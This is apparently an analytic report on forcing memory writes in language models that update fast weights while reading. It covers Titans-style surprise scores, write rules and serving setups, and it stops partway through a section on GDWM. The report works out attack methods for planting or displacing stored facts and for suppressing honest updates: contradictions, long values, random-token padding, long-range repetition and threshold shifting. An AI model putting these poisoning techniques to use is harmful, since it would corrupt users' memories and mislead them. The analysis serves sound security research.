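# Crafting inputs that force memory writes in models that learn as they read

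## How the text a model reads can rewrite its memory

A language model predicts text using billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training and, in most products, don't change them until the next release. Some newer models have a part whose weights keep changing while the model reads, so they act as a memory of what it has read. Test-time training is the general name for methods that update weights on the inputs a model receives in use. Several of these methods write more to this memory when the text is surprising. That could be a weakness, because much of what a model reads comes from strangers, and one who can work out what counts as surprising might choose words that force a write.

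### Context, notes and weights

Suppose an assistant has to remember that its user is allergic to peanuts. The simplest place to keep this fact is the context window, the text the model can consult directly when it produces the next word. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps two lists of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the window and compares each new token with all of them. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), this store grows with every token, the computation grows with the square of the length, and the model loses whatever falls outside the window. The fact also disappears when the conversation ends, which *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares to amnesia.

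Many products give a model memory by saving notes outside it. For example, software saves the line "allergic to peanuts" and pastes it back into the context when it looks relevant. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists MemGPT and Mem0 among the systems that keep information outside the model's weights. A note is ordinary text, so a user can read it, disagree with it and delete it.

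A memory made of weights stores a fact, such as a user's allergy, as small changes to thousands of numbers that also store everything else the memory has taken in. The memory stays the same size however long the text gets. But it has no separate entry for each fact that someone could read or delete, and anything an attacker adds is stored in the same numbers as the user's own facts.

Weights of this kind are called fast weights. Irie and Gershman trace the trainable version to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, in which one network generates changes to a second network's weights at every step. The first network's own weights stay fixed after training.

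### What happens during a write

Models with fast weights learn in two nested loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, in which developers adjust the slow weights over a huge body of text before release until the whole model predicts well. The inner loop is a small training process that runs as the model reads and changes only the fast weights. When the finished model reads an email, for example, the inner loop updates its memory.

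*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google Research paper, describes a design in which the slow weights turn each token into a key and a value for the inner loop to learn from. A key works like the label on a drawer and a value like the contents. For the sentence "the meeting is in room 12", the key might stand for "meeting room" and the value for "12", although real keys and values are lists of numbers without such tidy meanings. When a later token produces a similar label, the memory should return the contents.

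A loss measures how wrong the memory is. The associative loss is the squared error between the value the memory returns for a key and the value it should return. The gradient of the loss gives how steeply the loss changes with a small change in each weight, and therefore which direction to move that weight to reduce the loss.

A toy example shows how an attacker could use the text to set the size of a memory write. The memory is a single weight, equal to 1, and its output is the key multiplied by that weight. The text presents the key 1 with the value 3. The memory returns 1, so the error is 2. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) puts a factor of one half in front of the squared error, which makes the loss 2 and the gradient −2. A step of size 0.5 against the gradient moves the weight from 1 to 2. If the value were 11 instead, the gradient would be −10 and the same step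 would move the weight to 6. If the value were 1, the weight would not change.

A surprise score is the number a model uses to decide how much to write to memory. In the toy case it is the gradient. Other methods use how badly the model predicted the text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a passage. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

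### Why designers write selectively

Behrouz and colleagues note that when a model simply adds every key and value to a fixed-size memory, a long text overflows it and performance suffers badly. Their design therefore also has a forgetting gate, which shrinks old content to make room. Computation is limited too. Every write is a small piece of training, so a model that could skip the dull passages would use less computation.

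The choice of surprise comes from a finding in psychology that people remember events that violate their expectations. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a plain-language account of the work, gives two examples. If the memory already leads the model to expect an animal word and the word "cat" arrives, the gradient is small and the model can safely skip it. If a picture of a banana peel turns up in a financial report, the gradient is very large, and the peel gets priority for long-term storage.

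The example is odd, because someone who wants a summary of a financial report has little use for the banana peel, and the person who put it there is most likely a prankster or an attacker. Surprise is a reasonable guide to importance only when everyone who wrote the text wants the reader to understand it.

### Who supplies the text, and what they want

The attacker might be a user typing into a chat. A more worrying attacker is someone who writes a web page, document or email and waits for the model to read it, without ever talking to the model. People already attack models this way by hiding instructions in outside content, a technique called prompt injection. The blogger Sean Goedecke has asked how much worse "weights injection" would be. Both kinds of attacker control only part of what the model reads.

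Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which is realistic whenever a developer publishes the weights. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Fast weights add a complication absent from ordinary attacks on published models, because the memory's state depends on everything the model has read so far, which the author of a web page usually doesn't know. A passage that would cause a large write to an empty memory may cause only a small one if the model has just read three similar pages. Even an author who has the weights therefore needs text that works from many possible starting states.

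How much damage a write can do depends on how long it lasts and who shares the memory. If the software resets the memory after each sequence, the attacker's text has to be in the same sequence as whatever it is meant to affect. Users who corrupt a memory only they use mostly harm themselves, though they might still weaken the model's safeguards or run up the provider's bill. If the memory persists for one user, a single bad web page could affect that user's sessions for weeks. If many users share a persistent memory, any of them can attack all the others without having to get a document in front of them.

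An attacker might want to plant content so that, for example, a shopping assistant later recommends a particular firm. They might instead want to displace content by filling a limited memory with junk until an earlier fact, such as a peanut allergy, fades. Or they might want to waste computation by making the model perform as many updates as possible. Wasting computation requires no control over what the memory stores, but it works only where the surprise score decides how many updates the model runs. Any large write can displace content if it disturbs the numbers that store it. Planting content is the hardest because the model has to produce a particular answer later.

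An attack is impressive only if it gives the attacker more influence over the memory than another author would get from the same amount of text. The amplification ratio measures this by dividing the attacker's share of all memory writing by their share of the text. An attacker who supplies 1% of the tokens and causes 10% of the writing has a ratio of 10. A ratio of 1 means the attacker gets no advantage from the write rule, which turns a surprise score into an update.

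### What products use in late 2026

Deployed models are generally thought not to learn from what they read. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while answering. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes updates made in separate, controlled phases, when nobody is talking to the model. According to Lawfare, researchers have not yet made learning during use robust enough for contemporary models. Gradient Flow, in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, observes that stored notes are already appearing in products, and lists poisoning among the problems teams must solve before letting a model routinely change its own weights.

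All of that holds for slow weights, but the answer has changed for fast weights. The main example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which announced in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model runs in its apps and its paid programming interface. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use a mechanism named Kimi Delta Attention, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps all 69. Each of these layers holds a fast-weight memory. To update it, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the layer lets part of the old memory decay, computes the gap between the new value and what the memory predicted for it, and writes that gap, scaled by a single number. A larger gap means a larger write, all else being equal. Behrouz and colleagues, in the Titans paper, describe the older models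 that this mechanism builds on as working from "momentary surprise".

A surprise-dependent memory is in commercial use, but in a short-lived form. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (LMSYS, 2026) explains that the serving software gives each request one state of fixed size, overwrites it in place with every token, and frees the space when the request ends. Servers also keep snapshots of the state so that they don't have to reread a long opening that several requests share. vLLM, another serving program, reuses a snapshot only when the new request begins with exactly the same text, and makes a private copy before extending it (vLLM, 2026). The second request therefore starts from the state that its own text would have produced, so by design nothing leaks from one user's document into another user's session.

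That limits an attack on K3 but doesn't rule one out. A request can contain up to a million tokens, enough for dozens of web pages alongside the user's instructions, and chat software normally resends the whole conversation, including the attacker's page, at each turn. Trying to waste computation looks unpromising, because every token triggers exactly one overwrite, surprising or not. Displacing a fact from memory is also harder, because K3's other 24 layers use a form of ordinary attention and can access the original text directly, so they may still retrieve a fact that has faded from the fast weights.

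Longer-lived memories are still at the research stage. Google's researchers have presented benchmark results for the Titans architecture but have not named a product that uses it. Song and colleagues examined 24 papers on test-time training and related memory methods, and found that most of the evidence concerned better prediction within the same stream of text or compact storage of that text. Little of it addressed whether a single remark can change the model's behaviour after the original text is gone, which a later attack would require.

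### The difficulty of reproducing Titans

Titans is the natural model for testing surprise-based memory writing, but outsiders have struggled to build it. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had no official code when they reimplemented it for *Titans Revisited*, and the Titans paper left out important details. It omitted the number of attention heads and layers. It was also unclear whether predictions should come from the last chunk of text or from all chunks, and whether the main block was a single shallow unit or a layer to stack. The researchers built a small version and tried several options where the paper left a gap.

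Their results were mixed. Their version of Titans filled in masked words in news articles with 5.51% accuracy, compared with 5.58% for a conventional model with the same training budget and 5.23% for Titans without the memory. It recommended films slightly less well than an established system, but did much better with its memory than with attention alone. The memory by itself slightly outperformed two standard models on a forecasting task but fell short of the figures in the original paper.

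In their last experiment, the one most relevant to forced writes, Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the model and let only the memory's weights change, using the associative loss. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. They suspect that the frozen slow weights keep producing the same keys and values while the memory drifts away from what the rest of the model can use. If they are right, an attacker could change the memory a good deal while barely changing the answers. The evidence is thin, though, because the models were small and poor at the task, and average accuracy over news articles would not reveal one planted fact. Anyone who attacks "Titans" is also attacking somebody's reconstruction, so the results may depend on choices Google made differently.

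### Four claims

Whether someone can force a model to write what they choose comes down to four separate claims, any of which could fail.

1. Crafted text can raise the surprise score. The attacker has to manage this without seeing the current state of the memory, and perhaps in prose that looks normal to a filter.
2. A higher score causes more writing. Titans multiplies each gradient by a factor that the trained model computes from the token, and that factor could shrink the very writes an attacker is trying to enlarge.
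3. The extra writing changes later answers as the attacker wants. Song and colleagues updated models once on made-up access codes; the loss on the codes fell, yet the models never produced a code when asked.
4. All this is easier than it would be without a surprise-based rule. The fair comparison is with the same memory writing equally on every token, where an attacker with 1% of the text gets 1% of the writing and can still put something harmful in it.

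## What the surprise score measures

The first two claims depend on what the score measures. In Titans, it is the gradient of the associative loss, so it reflects how badly the memory recalls a token's value from its key. An ordinary-looking token can therefore score higher than one that looks strange to a reader.

### One write in Titans

By the time a token reaches the memory, it is a list of numbers, x. Behrouz and colleagues update the memory in four steps.

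1. Two matrices of slow weights turn x into a key k and a value v.
2. The memory M takes the key and returns a value, M(k), which gives an associative loss of ‖M(k) − v‖².
3. The model computes the gradient of this loss for every weight in the memory.
4. The model multiplies the gradient by a step size θ and subtracts the result from the memory's weights.

In symbols, new M = old M − θ × gradient. Titans also adds a fading share of earlier writes to each new one (momentum) and applies its forgetting gate to old M.

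Titans writes every token to memory, with no on/off gate, in proportion to the token's gradient and step size. Even an expected word causes a small write under the equations, although Behrouz and colleagues describe it in their plain-language account as one the model can skip.

The size of a memory write is the size of the gradient times the step size, and both depend on the token. A token with a gradient of size 4 and a step size of 0.1 changes the memory by 0.4, while one with a gradient of size 2 and a step size of 0.3 changes it by 0.6. An attacker who finds text that produces a large step size may not need a large gradient.

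An attacker controls only part of x, because x is more than the word itself. In one version of Titans, attention combines the tokens of a passage with what the memory already holds about them, and the memory learns from the result. A small filter also blends each key and value with those of neighbouring tokens. The same sentence can therefore produce different keys and values on two web pages.

To run faster, Titans processes text in chunks, which also helps the attacker. It compares every token in a chunk with the memory as it stood when the chunk began. If a page repeats a false statement five times within one chunk, the fifth copy scores about as high as the first because the memory hasn't yet learned from the earlier four. Repetition lowers the score only from the next chunk on.

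### Contradiction and novelty in a linear memory

The simplest memory is linear, a single matrix that multiplies a key to return a value. When Behrouz and colleagues replaced their deeper memory with a linear one, perplexity rose from 27.01 to 28.49, so the linear version is worse but still works. A linear memory also makes the surprise score easy to calculate by hand.

Call the gap between the returned value and the correct one the error, Mk − v. Its length is the recall error. The loss is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the error. Increasing the weight in row i and column j of M by a tiny amount changes the i-th number of the error by that amount times the j-th number of the key. It therefore changes the loss by 2 × (i-th number of the error) × (j-th number of the key) × the tiny amount. Doing this for every weight gives the whole gradient:

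gradient = 2(Mk − v)kᵀ

The small T, for "transposed", turns the key on its side, so that the product is a table with one entry for each weight. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a paper on image models, calls the key in such a product the write address and the error the write signal. The key determines where in the memory the change goes, and the error determines what the change is.

The size of this table (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 2 × the recall error × the length of the key. Titans scales every key to length 1, so the size of the gradient is twice the recall error. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the comparisons below, and it disappears if the loss is multiplied by one half, as in the earlier one-weight example and in an appendix to the Titans paper.

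Suppose all values have length 1 and the memory holds one fact, "the meeting is in room 12", which it recalls exactly. The table gives the score for four things the model might read next. "Unseen" means the new key is at right angles to the stored one, so the memory returns zero for it. "Unrelated" means the new value is at right angles to the old one.

| What the model reads | Recall error | Size of gradient |
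|---|---|---|
| The stored key with its stored value | 0 | 0 |
| An unseen key with any value | 1 | 2 |
| The stored key with an unrelated value | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| The stored key with the opposite value | 2 | 4 |

In this toy memory, a contradiction produces a larger write than a new fact because the write has to cancel the old value as well as add the new one. With a step size of 0.5, a single write fully replaces the old value with its opposite.

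The largest writes come from statements that conflict with something the memory already holds, and they change what is stored under that same key. If the memory reads text from strangers, both properties help an attacker who wants to replace a stored fact, such as the user's peanut allergy. A designer who hears "surprise" probably thinks of attention to new information rather than conflict with stored information.

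The attacker's advantage also grows when the memory already stores more of the surrounding text. Suppose one token in ten is the attacker's contradiction, with a gradient of 4, and step sizes are equal. If the other nine tokens are all new facts with gradients of 2, the attacker causes 4/22 of the writing, or 18%, which is an amplification ratio of 1.8. If six of those nine are already stored and have gradients of zero, the attacker causes 4/10 of the writing and the ratio is 4.

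### How far the toy result carries over

The example assumes exact recall. If the memory has partly forgotten the fact and returns half of the stored value, the opposite value gives an error of 1.5 and a gradient of 3. If it has completely forgotten the fact, the contradiction scores 2, the same as any new fact. A crowded memory also returns nonzero values for keys it has never seen, because new keys overlap with old ones, so some new facts will score above 2 and others below. The gap between contradiction and novelty should therefore be widest for facts the memory recalls accurately, and narrow for the rest.

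It also assumes that values are bounded. Behrouz and colleagues scale keys to length 1 but don't describe scaling values. An unseen key with a value of length 3 gives a gradient of 6, which is larger than the gradient from the contradiction in the table. An attacker who can find tokens with unusually long values therefore doesn't need a contradiction, unless the designer has replaced the squared error with a robust loss that limits the gradient, as *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

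The hardest assumption to meet is that some text produces the opposite value. Attackers choose words, but the slow weights turn them into keys and values. "The meeting is in room 14" contradicts "the meeting is in room 12" in English, but the values for the two numbers may be almost the same, in which case the write is tiny. For values of length 1, a contradiction causes a larger write than a new fact only if the angle between the old and new values is more than 60 degrees.

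A value may not have an exact opposite. Titans passes its values through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but never returns anything below about −0.28. If this is the last step in computing a value, a value containing 0.5 has no exact opposite. Two values without any negative numbers can still be at right angles, which gives a gradient of 2.83, so a weaker form of the result still holds.

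The attacker can't choose the key and the value separately, either, because both come from the same x. In the simplest design, where the key matrix is invertible, two tokens with the same key before scaling must have the same x and therefore the same value, so an attacker can't pair one key with two conflicting values. Real models give an attacker some room, because neighbouring tokens also affect the key and the value, keys may be shorter than x and lose some of its detail, and keys that are close but not identical share most of what is stored. Measuring how much room would take experiments on a trained model.

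Finally, the result needs a squared-error loss, which not every model uses. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues sort memory designs by their inner loss. Titans, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and TTT-Linear use the squared error. RetNet, Mamba and several others use a dot product, which favors outputs that point in the same direction as the value. With the dot product, the model adds the value at the key's address whatever the memory already holds. If their values have equal length, a repetition, a new fact and a contradiction all cause equally large writes. Such a model has fast weights but no surprise for an attacker to exploit, though an attacker could still force larger writes with longer values.

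### Why strange text need not score high

People use "surprise" for at least three different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Surprisal is calculated from the probabilities in the model's final output. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9 nats. Surprisal roughly matches a reader's sense of which text is strange, since typing errors, random characters and sudden changes of subject all get low probabilities.

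Some systems use surprisal to decide what to learn. *Autolearn* (2026) describes a system that averages surprisal over a window of tokens and flags a passage for further processing when the average exceeds a threshold. At this stage, the flag shows only that the model predicted the passage badly, so it can't distinguish new information from corrupted text or gibberish.

The associative loss is computed in a layer inside the model and doesn't include the probability of the next word. It measures how well the memory maps the key of a token that has already arrived to that token's value. The Titans score for "cat" would be low if the memory already returned the right value for its key, which may or may not happen when an animal word is likely. The example in which "cat" scores low because the model already expects an animal therefore confuses the memory's error with next-word prediction.

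Associative loss can be zero even on text with very high surprisal. In the plain design, if the key matrix is invertible and we ignore the scaling of keys, one fixed matrix maps every possible key to the correct value by undoing the key projection and applying the value projection. A memory that contained this matrix would have zero associative loss on any text, including random characters. Training is unlikely to produce such a memory, because it would learn nothing from what it read. But a memory could well contain part of such a general rule, and strange tokens that follow the rule would score low.

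Ordinary words can also score high. Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, measured this in a small model with 15.8 million weights, which read simple stories containing a planted eight-digit pass key. A filter was supposed to keep exact copies of the tokens with the highest associative loss, roughly the top 5%. The digits were by far the oddest thing in the story, yet when they came a tenth of the way through the text, the filter had kept only 0–1% of them by the time the model needed them. When they came halfway through one of the two longer texts, it had kept 49–66%.

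Swamynathan's explanation is that the fast weights haven't adapted to anything yet at the beginning of a text, so every token has a high loss and the pass key doesn't stand out. The measurement comes from one small model that never learned to retrieve the key, and the paper retracts an earlier version's claims of better recall. But the explanation doesn't depend on those claims, and Swamynathan suggests that the same thing may happen in Titans. If it does, the effect would be slightly different because Titans has no filter. An attacker's text at the beginning would cause large writes, but so would any other text there, and the amplification ratio would stay close to 1. The ratio would probably be higher in the middle of a long, repetitive document.

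The two quantities probably go together to some degree. In *When to Ponder*, Sim (2026) trained fast-weight layers on top of four sizes of GPT-2 and tested them on computer code. The loss inside the layer, a close relative of the associative loss, correlated with how much an update reduced next-token prediction error, with coefficients from 0.43 to 0.84 on Python code. This result doesn't show how the loss relates to how surprising the text was beforehand. Sim also noticed from examples that the model tended to update where its output probabilities were more spread out, but gave no figure. So surprisal may be a usable hint for an attacker who can't see inside the model, but this evidence doesn't establish that it is a good one.

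It is also unclear whether a high associative loss means that the model has failed to remember something. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, gave models extra update steps on each input. Extra steps usually lower the inner loss, but performance on the task got steadily worse. They also retrained models from scratch with the sign of every update reversed, so that each write increased the inner loss. A language model trained this way reached a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43. They conclude that the inner loop mixes information in a way that training has made useful, and that "memory" is the wrong word for it.

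The reversed-sign result is weaker evidence about Titans than about the models tested, which used the dot-product loss. With that loss, reversing the update stores the negative of each value, and the slow weights can learn to compensate. With the squared error that Titans uses, a reversed update increases the recall error, which makes the next update on the same key even larger. Liu and colleagues expect their conclusions to cover Titans but haven't tested it. Their work is still a good reason to treat the score as a measure of how badly one layer fits its own keys and values, and to check separately what the model can recall.

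The third quantity is the gradient, which differs from the loss. In the linear memory, the two rise together. The opposite value in the table has four times the loss of an unseen key (4 against 1) and twice the gradient. Swamynathan relies on this relationship when applying the pass-key result to Titans, but it can fail in deeper memories, which Titans normally uses.

Suppose a memory has two weights in a row, both equal to 1, with a function between them that turns negative numbers into zero. If the key is 1 and the value is 3, the memory returns 1. The loss is 4 and the gradient is −4 for each weight, or about 5.7 in total size. If the key is −1 and the value is 3, the memory returns 0 and the loss is 9. But the gradient is zero, because no small change to either weight would alter the output, so this input causes no write despite having more than twice the loss. Smoother functions rarely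 give a gradient of exactly zero, but they can still make it small when the loss is large. An attacker trying to force a write in such a memory may therefore do better to aim for a large gradient than a high loss.

### Input gradients and parameter gradients

In the Titans paper, Behrouz and colleagues describe surprise as the model's gradient "with respect to the input", but their equation subtracts the gradient from the memory's weights. This only works if the gradient has one number for each weight, so it must be the gradient with respect to the weights, also known as the parameter gradient. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, repeats this error and also describes the Titans update as gated. *Mela* (2026), which uses the same kind of memory, avoids the error by describing the gradient as a measure of how far the input departs from what the model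 currently expects.

The parameter gradient measures how the loss on a fixed text changes with small changes to the weights, and it gives the direction and size of a write. The input gradient instead holds the weights fixed and measures how the loss changes with small changes to the input, which shows how sensitive the model is to tampering.

Research on fooling image classifiers mostly concerns input gradients. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) show that a small, well-chosen change to an image raises the loss by about the size of the change times the size of the input gradient. If the input gradient has size 5, a change of size 0.01 can add about 0.05 to the loss. Titans doesn't necessarily write most when the model is easiest to fool in this way, though the phrase in the Titans paper, taken literally,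 might suggest that it does.

A memory with a single weight is enough to see why. Its output is the weight times the key. Let the weight be 0, the key 1 and the value 1. The parameter gradient is −2, as large as for any new fact of that length. The gradient with respect to the key is 0, because an empty memory returns zero whatever the key is. Now let the weight be 10 and the value 9.9. The memory is nearly right, so the parameter gradient is only 0.2. But the gradient with respect to the key is 2, because the large weight magnifies any change in the key. The first input causes a large write and is insensitive to changes in its key, and the second is the other way round. (In a full model, changing x would also change the value, which affects the loss by a separate route.)

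An attacker wants to increase the size of the parameter gradient, preferably multiplied by the step size. To find words that do this, the attacker calculates how that size responds to changes in the input, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. A white-box attacker with a guess about the state of the memory can compute this. The attacker can't change a token by a small amount, so the calculation only suggests replacement tokens, and the attacker has to try them and see what score they get. Researchers have done related searches to build optimised canaries, which are planted training examples tuned to make memorisation easier to measure.

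A black-box attacker can't compute either gradient. If the service reveals token probabilities, the attacker can calculate surprisal instead, but surprisal may not track the surprise score in the model under attack.

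## Rules that decide what gets written, and how an input moves them

A surprise score has no effect until a write rule uses it, and the size of the effect depends on the rule. Among the published rules, a crafted passage could at best roughly double an attacker's influence under one and multiply it almost a hundredfold under another.

### What the amplification ratio counts

The amplification ratio is the attacker's share of the writing divided by their share of the text. Text is easy to count in tokens or passages, but the measure of writing depends on the rule. It is the number of updates if the rule only chooses between updating and skipping, or their total weight if the rule weights some updates more than others. Ratios under different rules are therefore not strictly comparable, and they don't show whether the writing changes an answer.

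An attacker can cause at most all of the memory writing, so the ratio can't exceed 100 for an attacker who controls 1% of the text, or 2 for one who controls half.

None of the papers discussed below calculates this ratio. The worked ratios are this report's own calculations, using the published formulas and invented inputs. They show what a rule permits and are not measurements of a running model.

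Extra memory writes can do harm even when the text contains no attack. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Select-TTT* on Llama-3.1-8B with chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, using a benchmark that records which session holds the answer to each question. When they strengthened the writes from chunks without the answer, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.6%, below the 33.4% the model scored with no memory writes. An attacker with one web page would presumably do less damage, because the test strengthened the writes from all the irrelevant chunks together.

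### A threshold that follows the text

Sim designed PonderTTT to skip updates on text that the model already handles well. The method splits text into chunks of 512 tokens and computes a reconstruction loss, a form of the associative loss, for each chunk. If the loss is above a threshold τ, the model updates its fast weights on that chunk. Otherwise it skips the update.

The threshold starts at the median loss of roughly the first 16 chunks. After that it moves, to keep the running share of chunks that trigger an update, r, close to 50%:

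new r = 0.9 × old r + 0.1 × d

new τ = old τ × (1 + 0.1 × (old r − 0.5))

Here d is 1 if the chunk triggered an update and 0 if it didn't. Too many updates raise the threshold and too few lower it.

The gate works on text not crafted to manipulate it, but the score contributes less than the headline result implies. On Python code, the smallest model's average loss per token was 2.324 with no updates, 2.017 with updates on a random half of the chunks, and 1.977 with the gate. Sim reports that, compared with no updates, the gate recovers 82–89% of the gain from a near-ideal choice of chunks, made with knowledge of which updates would help. That includes gains that random choice would also deliver. Measured from random choice, the gate recovers 28–49%, calculated from the same tables. The score helped more on programming languages that the memory layer had never trained on, where it cut the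 loss by up to 16% compared with random choice. All of these results come from single runs on GPT-2 models.

The fixed update rate limits the share of updates an attacker can cause. If the attacker supplies 10 chunks out of 100, all 10 trigger updates, and the gate holds the total at 50, the attacker causes 20% of the updates with 10% of the text, a ratio of 2. No crafted text can exceed that ratio if the gate actually updates on half of the chunks. But the rate doesn't limit the size of each update. If each crafted chunk also causes a write twice as large as an ordinary chunk does, the attacker's share of the total writing rises to a third and the ratio to 3.3.

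If a gate normally updates the memory on a fraction ρ of the chunks, crafted inputs can multiply the number of updates by at most 1/ρ. *AURA* (2026), a memory for robots, has a learned gate with a default target rate of 15%, so its limit is about 6.7 times. Only a penalty during training holds the gate to that rate, so crafted inputs might raise it in use. Designers usually make a memory more selective to save computation, but this also makes each forced write a larger increase relative to the normal number of writes.

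It is unclear whether gibberish, the obvious candidate, would trigger PonderTTT's gate. In the one relevant test, Sim shuffled the tokens in every sequence and found that the method reduced the loss by only 0.8%, against 14.9% on normal code. The model therefore gains almost nothing from writing shuffled text to memory. But because every sequence was shuffled, the test can't show whether the gate would pick shuffled chunks over normal ones.

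The position of the strange text within a chunk may matter too. Sim says in an appendix that the gate uses the loss from the last mini-batch position, but elsewhere says it uses a full-sequence loss. If the appendix is right, a few odd tokens at the end of a chunk could trigger an update on all 512 tokens, including an ordinary-looking false statement near the beginning.

### Shifting the threshold

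An attacker can also move the threshold, and so change what happens to everybody else's text.

Suppose the running rate is at its target of 0.5 when 20 consecutive crafted chunks trigger updates. The rate climbs to 0.94, and the threshold, which the crafted chunks must keep exceeding, rises to about 1.7 times its starting value. Ordinary chunks with losses only a little above the old threshold no longer trigger updates. The threshold keeps rising after the attacker stops because the running rate takes several chunks to fall back to its target. If no later chunk triggers an update, the threshold peaks six chunks after the attack at about twice its starting value.

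Suppose the attack is followed by honest chunks with losses 20% above the old threshold. Without the attack, the model would have updated on the first of them, but now it skips 25 in a row, or 12,800 tokens, before the threshold falls far enough. Over all 45 chunks, the attacker supplies 44% of the text and causes all of the writing, a ratio of 2.25. This is slightly above the supposed limit of 2 because the model updated on only 44% of the chunks, which is below the gate's target.

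Twenty dull chunks lower the threshold to about 0.57 times its starting value. The attacker can then add a false statement in ordinary prose that would previously have scored too low to cause an update. This could help the attacker evade a filter that looks for strange text. It doesn't improve the ratio, because honest text also crosses the threshold more easily and the dull chunks use up the attacker's text without causing any writes.

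Someone who supplies more than half of the calibration chunks can set the starting threshold to almost any value. A smaller share is probably wasted, given Swamynathan's evidence that everything scores high at the start of a text.

Threshold shifting would be more worrying if the threshold persisted after the document ended, and Sim's settings suggest that it does. The training sequences are 1,024 tokens long, which is two chunks, while calibration alone takes about 16 chunks, so the threshold has to carry over from one sequence to the next. If a service used a single threshold for all its users, one user could keep another user's text out of memory even if their fast weights were separate.

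### Weighting by perplexity

A gate treats all text that passes it the same way. TLM, the method in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), goes further and gives the most surprising texts the most influence on training. It adapts a model to a subject such as medicine by training it on people's questions, without the answers. The training makes the questions less surprising to the model by updating a small set of add-on weights (LoRA adapters) and leaving the original weights unchanged.

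The weight of a text x depends on its perplexity P:

S(x) = 0.10 × P ÷ e³ if P is above e³, and 0 otherwise

The cutoff e³ is about 20, and the model skips any text below it. For the rest, training minimises S(x) × P.

This objective counts the perplexity P twice. The usual training loss for a language model is log P, and the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P. The weight S contributes another factor of P, and the method treats S as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The usual gradient is therefore multiplied by 0.10 × P² ÷ e³.

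If 99 honest texts each have a perplexity of 30 and one crafted text has a perplexity of 3,000, the squared perplexities are 900 for each honest text, or 89,100 in all, and 9 million for the crafted one. If the gradients are otherwise equal, the crafted text accounts for about 99% of the total factor but only 1% of the texts. The ratio of those two shares is 99, and the ceiling is 100. If the software minimised log-perplexity, as most training code does, the factor would grow only in proportion to perplexity, and the crafted text would account for about half of the total.

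An attacker needs no skill to produce text with a perplexity of 3,000. No model can predict tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 better than chance, so a long enough string of them has a perplexity of about 100,000 or more. The attacker can also attach a meaningful statement to the random tokens, because the rule scores each text as a whole. If half of the tokens are random and the other half have a perplexity of 20, the whole text has a perplexity of about 1,400. The model then trains on the statement with the higher weight produced by the random tokens.

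The model changes much less than these weights suggest. Hu and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A gradient 10,000 times larger than usual also increases the divisor, so with Adam's standard settings the step is about three times as large as one from a steady, ordinary gradient.

The inflated divisor comes down very slowly, so over the next hundred texts, ordinary gradients would produce steps roughly 300 times smaller than normal, unless the software caps large gradients before they reach Adam. The attacker would have stored little but largely stopped the model from learning anything else. This resembles threshold shifting, but takes one text instead of 20 chunks.

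The weighting helps honest users only a little. With Llama3-8B, training on the questions with no cutoff or weights improved the overlap with reference answers by 30–84% across four subjects. Adding the cutoff and weights improved the scores by a further 0.6–5.1% and avoided 4.6% of the backward passes, the computations that produce gradients. Hu and colleagues also tried higher cutoffs, up to e⁶ (about 400). Even without an attacker, the results got worse when the cutoff was so high that the model trained on only the most surprising texts.

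The cutoff matters more when the model learns as questions arrive. In that version of the experiment, the number of backward passes fell from 5,000 to 1,514, because questions on a familiar subject became easier and dropped below the cutoff. Fresh noise would never drop below it. If only 30% of honest texts still exceed the cutoff, an attacker whose texts always exceed it triggers about 3.3 times as many writes per text, before any weighting. That ratio rises as the model gets better at its subject.

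### Dividing a fixed number of steps

TLM can't distinguish a difficult medical question from random characters. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling*, designed their score to make that kind of distinction. Their method, GDWM, splits a document into chunks of 1,024 tokens and predicts every token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the previous 512 tokens. The score of a chunk is the average gap between the two predictions:

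U = average of |log P(token, given everything before it) − log P(token, given the last 512 tokens)|

A random serial number is as unpredictable from the whole document as from the last few paragraphs, so the gap is close to zero. The name of a character who last appeared 20 pages ago is hard to guess from the last few paragraphs but easier from the whole book, so it scores high. The score is meant to direct updates to text that depends on distant parts of the document.

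Noise that would dominate TLM therefore scores very low here. But an attacker can still raise the score by repeating text over a long distance. For example, a web page could list 600 random words and then repeat the list many times. From the second copy on, the model can predict nearly every word from the whole page, but not from the last 512 tokens, which don't contain the previous copy of the next word.

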